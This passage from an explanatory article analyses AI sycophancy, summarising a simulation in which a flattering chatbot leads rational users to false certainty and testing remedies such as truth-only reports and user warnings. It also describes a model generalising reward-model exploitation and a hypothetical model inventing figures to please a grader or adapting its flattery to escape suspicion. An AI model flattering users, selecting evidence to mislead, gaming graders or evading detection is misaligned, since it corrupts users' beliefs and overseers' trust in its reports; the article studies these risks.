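Each report therefore multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5:

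odds of the false answer = 1.5^(reports for the false answer − reports for the true answer)

To be 99% sure of the false answer, the user has to hear 12 more reports for it than against it. With an honest bot, the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. Sycophancy makes it much more likely by creating a loop. One report in favour of the false answer raises the user's belief in it to 60%, so they are more likely to voice it in the next round and have the bot confirm it. A second report for it raises the belief to 69%, and a third to 77%.

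Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value of π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The share of users who became at least 99% sure of the false answer was significantly higher at π = 0.1 than with an honest bot. At π = 1 it reached 50%, because the reports no longer carried information about the world and the user was equally likely to settle on either answer. They cite SycEval's estimates of between 50% and 70% as a rough guide to π in real chatbots. A bot that made up evidence at random misled fewer users than a sycophantic one at every value of π above zero, so the harm did not come from fabrication alone.

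They then tried two remedies. The first was a bot that could report only true evidence. It misled users less often, but still significantly more often than an honest bot, even at π = 0.1, because it could choose which true evidence to report. When the user voices the false answer, an honest bot has a 40% chance of reporting evidence for it. A sycophantic bot can report such evidence whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence points that way, which happens 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of the time.

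The second remedy was to warn the user, who then knew how a sycophantic bot chose its reports and estimated π from the conversation. This also reduced the harm, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, users still became falsely certain significantly more often than with an honest bot. At higher values, users could tell that the bot was flattering them and stopped trusting it. With both remedies, the effect remained significant from π = 0.2 upward. With warned users, the sycophantic bot that selected true reports was more effective than the one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

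Chandra and colleagues stress that the bot has no goal of convincing the user of either answer, and that false certainty emerges from the interaction. On sycophantic turns, the bot does work out which report will most strengthen the user's stated view. But the user receives only the reports, so a bot that produced the same ones out of habit, or because an agreeable character would give them, would leave the user with the same beliefs. The simulation shows that even a perfectly rational user can't rely on good reasoning for protection, whatever causes the sycophancy. It doesn't measure how real people respond, and it includes only evidence for and against a claim, not praise.

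### Why motive still matters

The simulated bot keeps the same value of π whatever the user does. Whether another bot would do the same depends on its motive. Suppose a warned user becomes suspicious of a bot that flatters them 80% of the time. A bot flattering out of habit would continue and lose the user's trust. A bot seeking approval would detect the suspicion and flatter less often, or switch from invented evidence to carefully chosen facts. Warned users are easiest to mislead under these conditions. Public warnings about sycophancy might therefore work well against the first bot and poorly against the second, even if both had behaved identically until then.

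An experiment at Anthropic supports the general point. Researchers trained a model to exploit certain known biases of the reward models used to score it, and it went on to exploit other biases that its final training had never rewarded. Someone could have predicted this from knowing that the model was trying to please reward models, but not from thinking it had learned a list of tricks.

The bicycle-shop model could likewise behave very differently in its next job. Suppose a bank uses it to write a summary of the plan, and software scores the summary for completeness. A model that pursued only the user's thanks would have no user to please, but one that pursued good marks from any grader might invent figures to fill the gaps. The second model would be most worrying in work that people can't easily check. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* warns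 that in such work AI advisers might tell us what we want to hear and AI researchers might produce solutions that only look as if they work.
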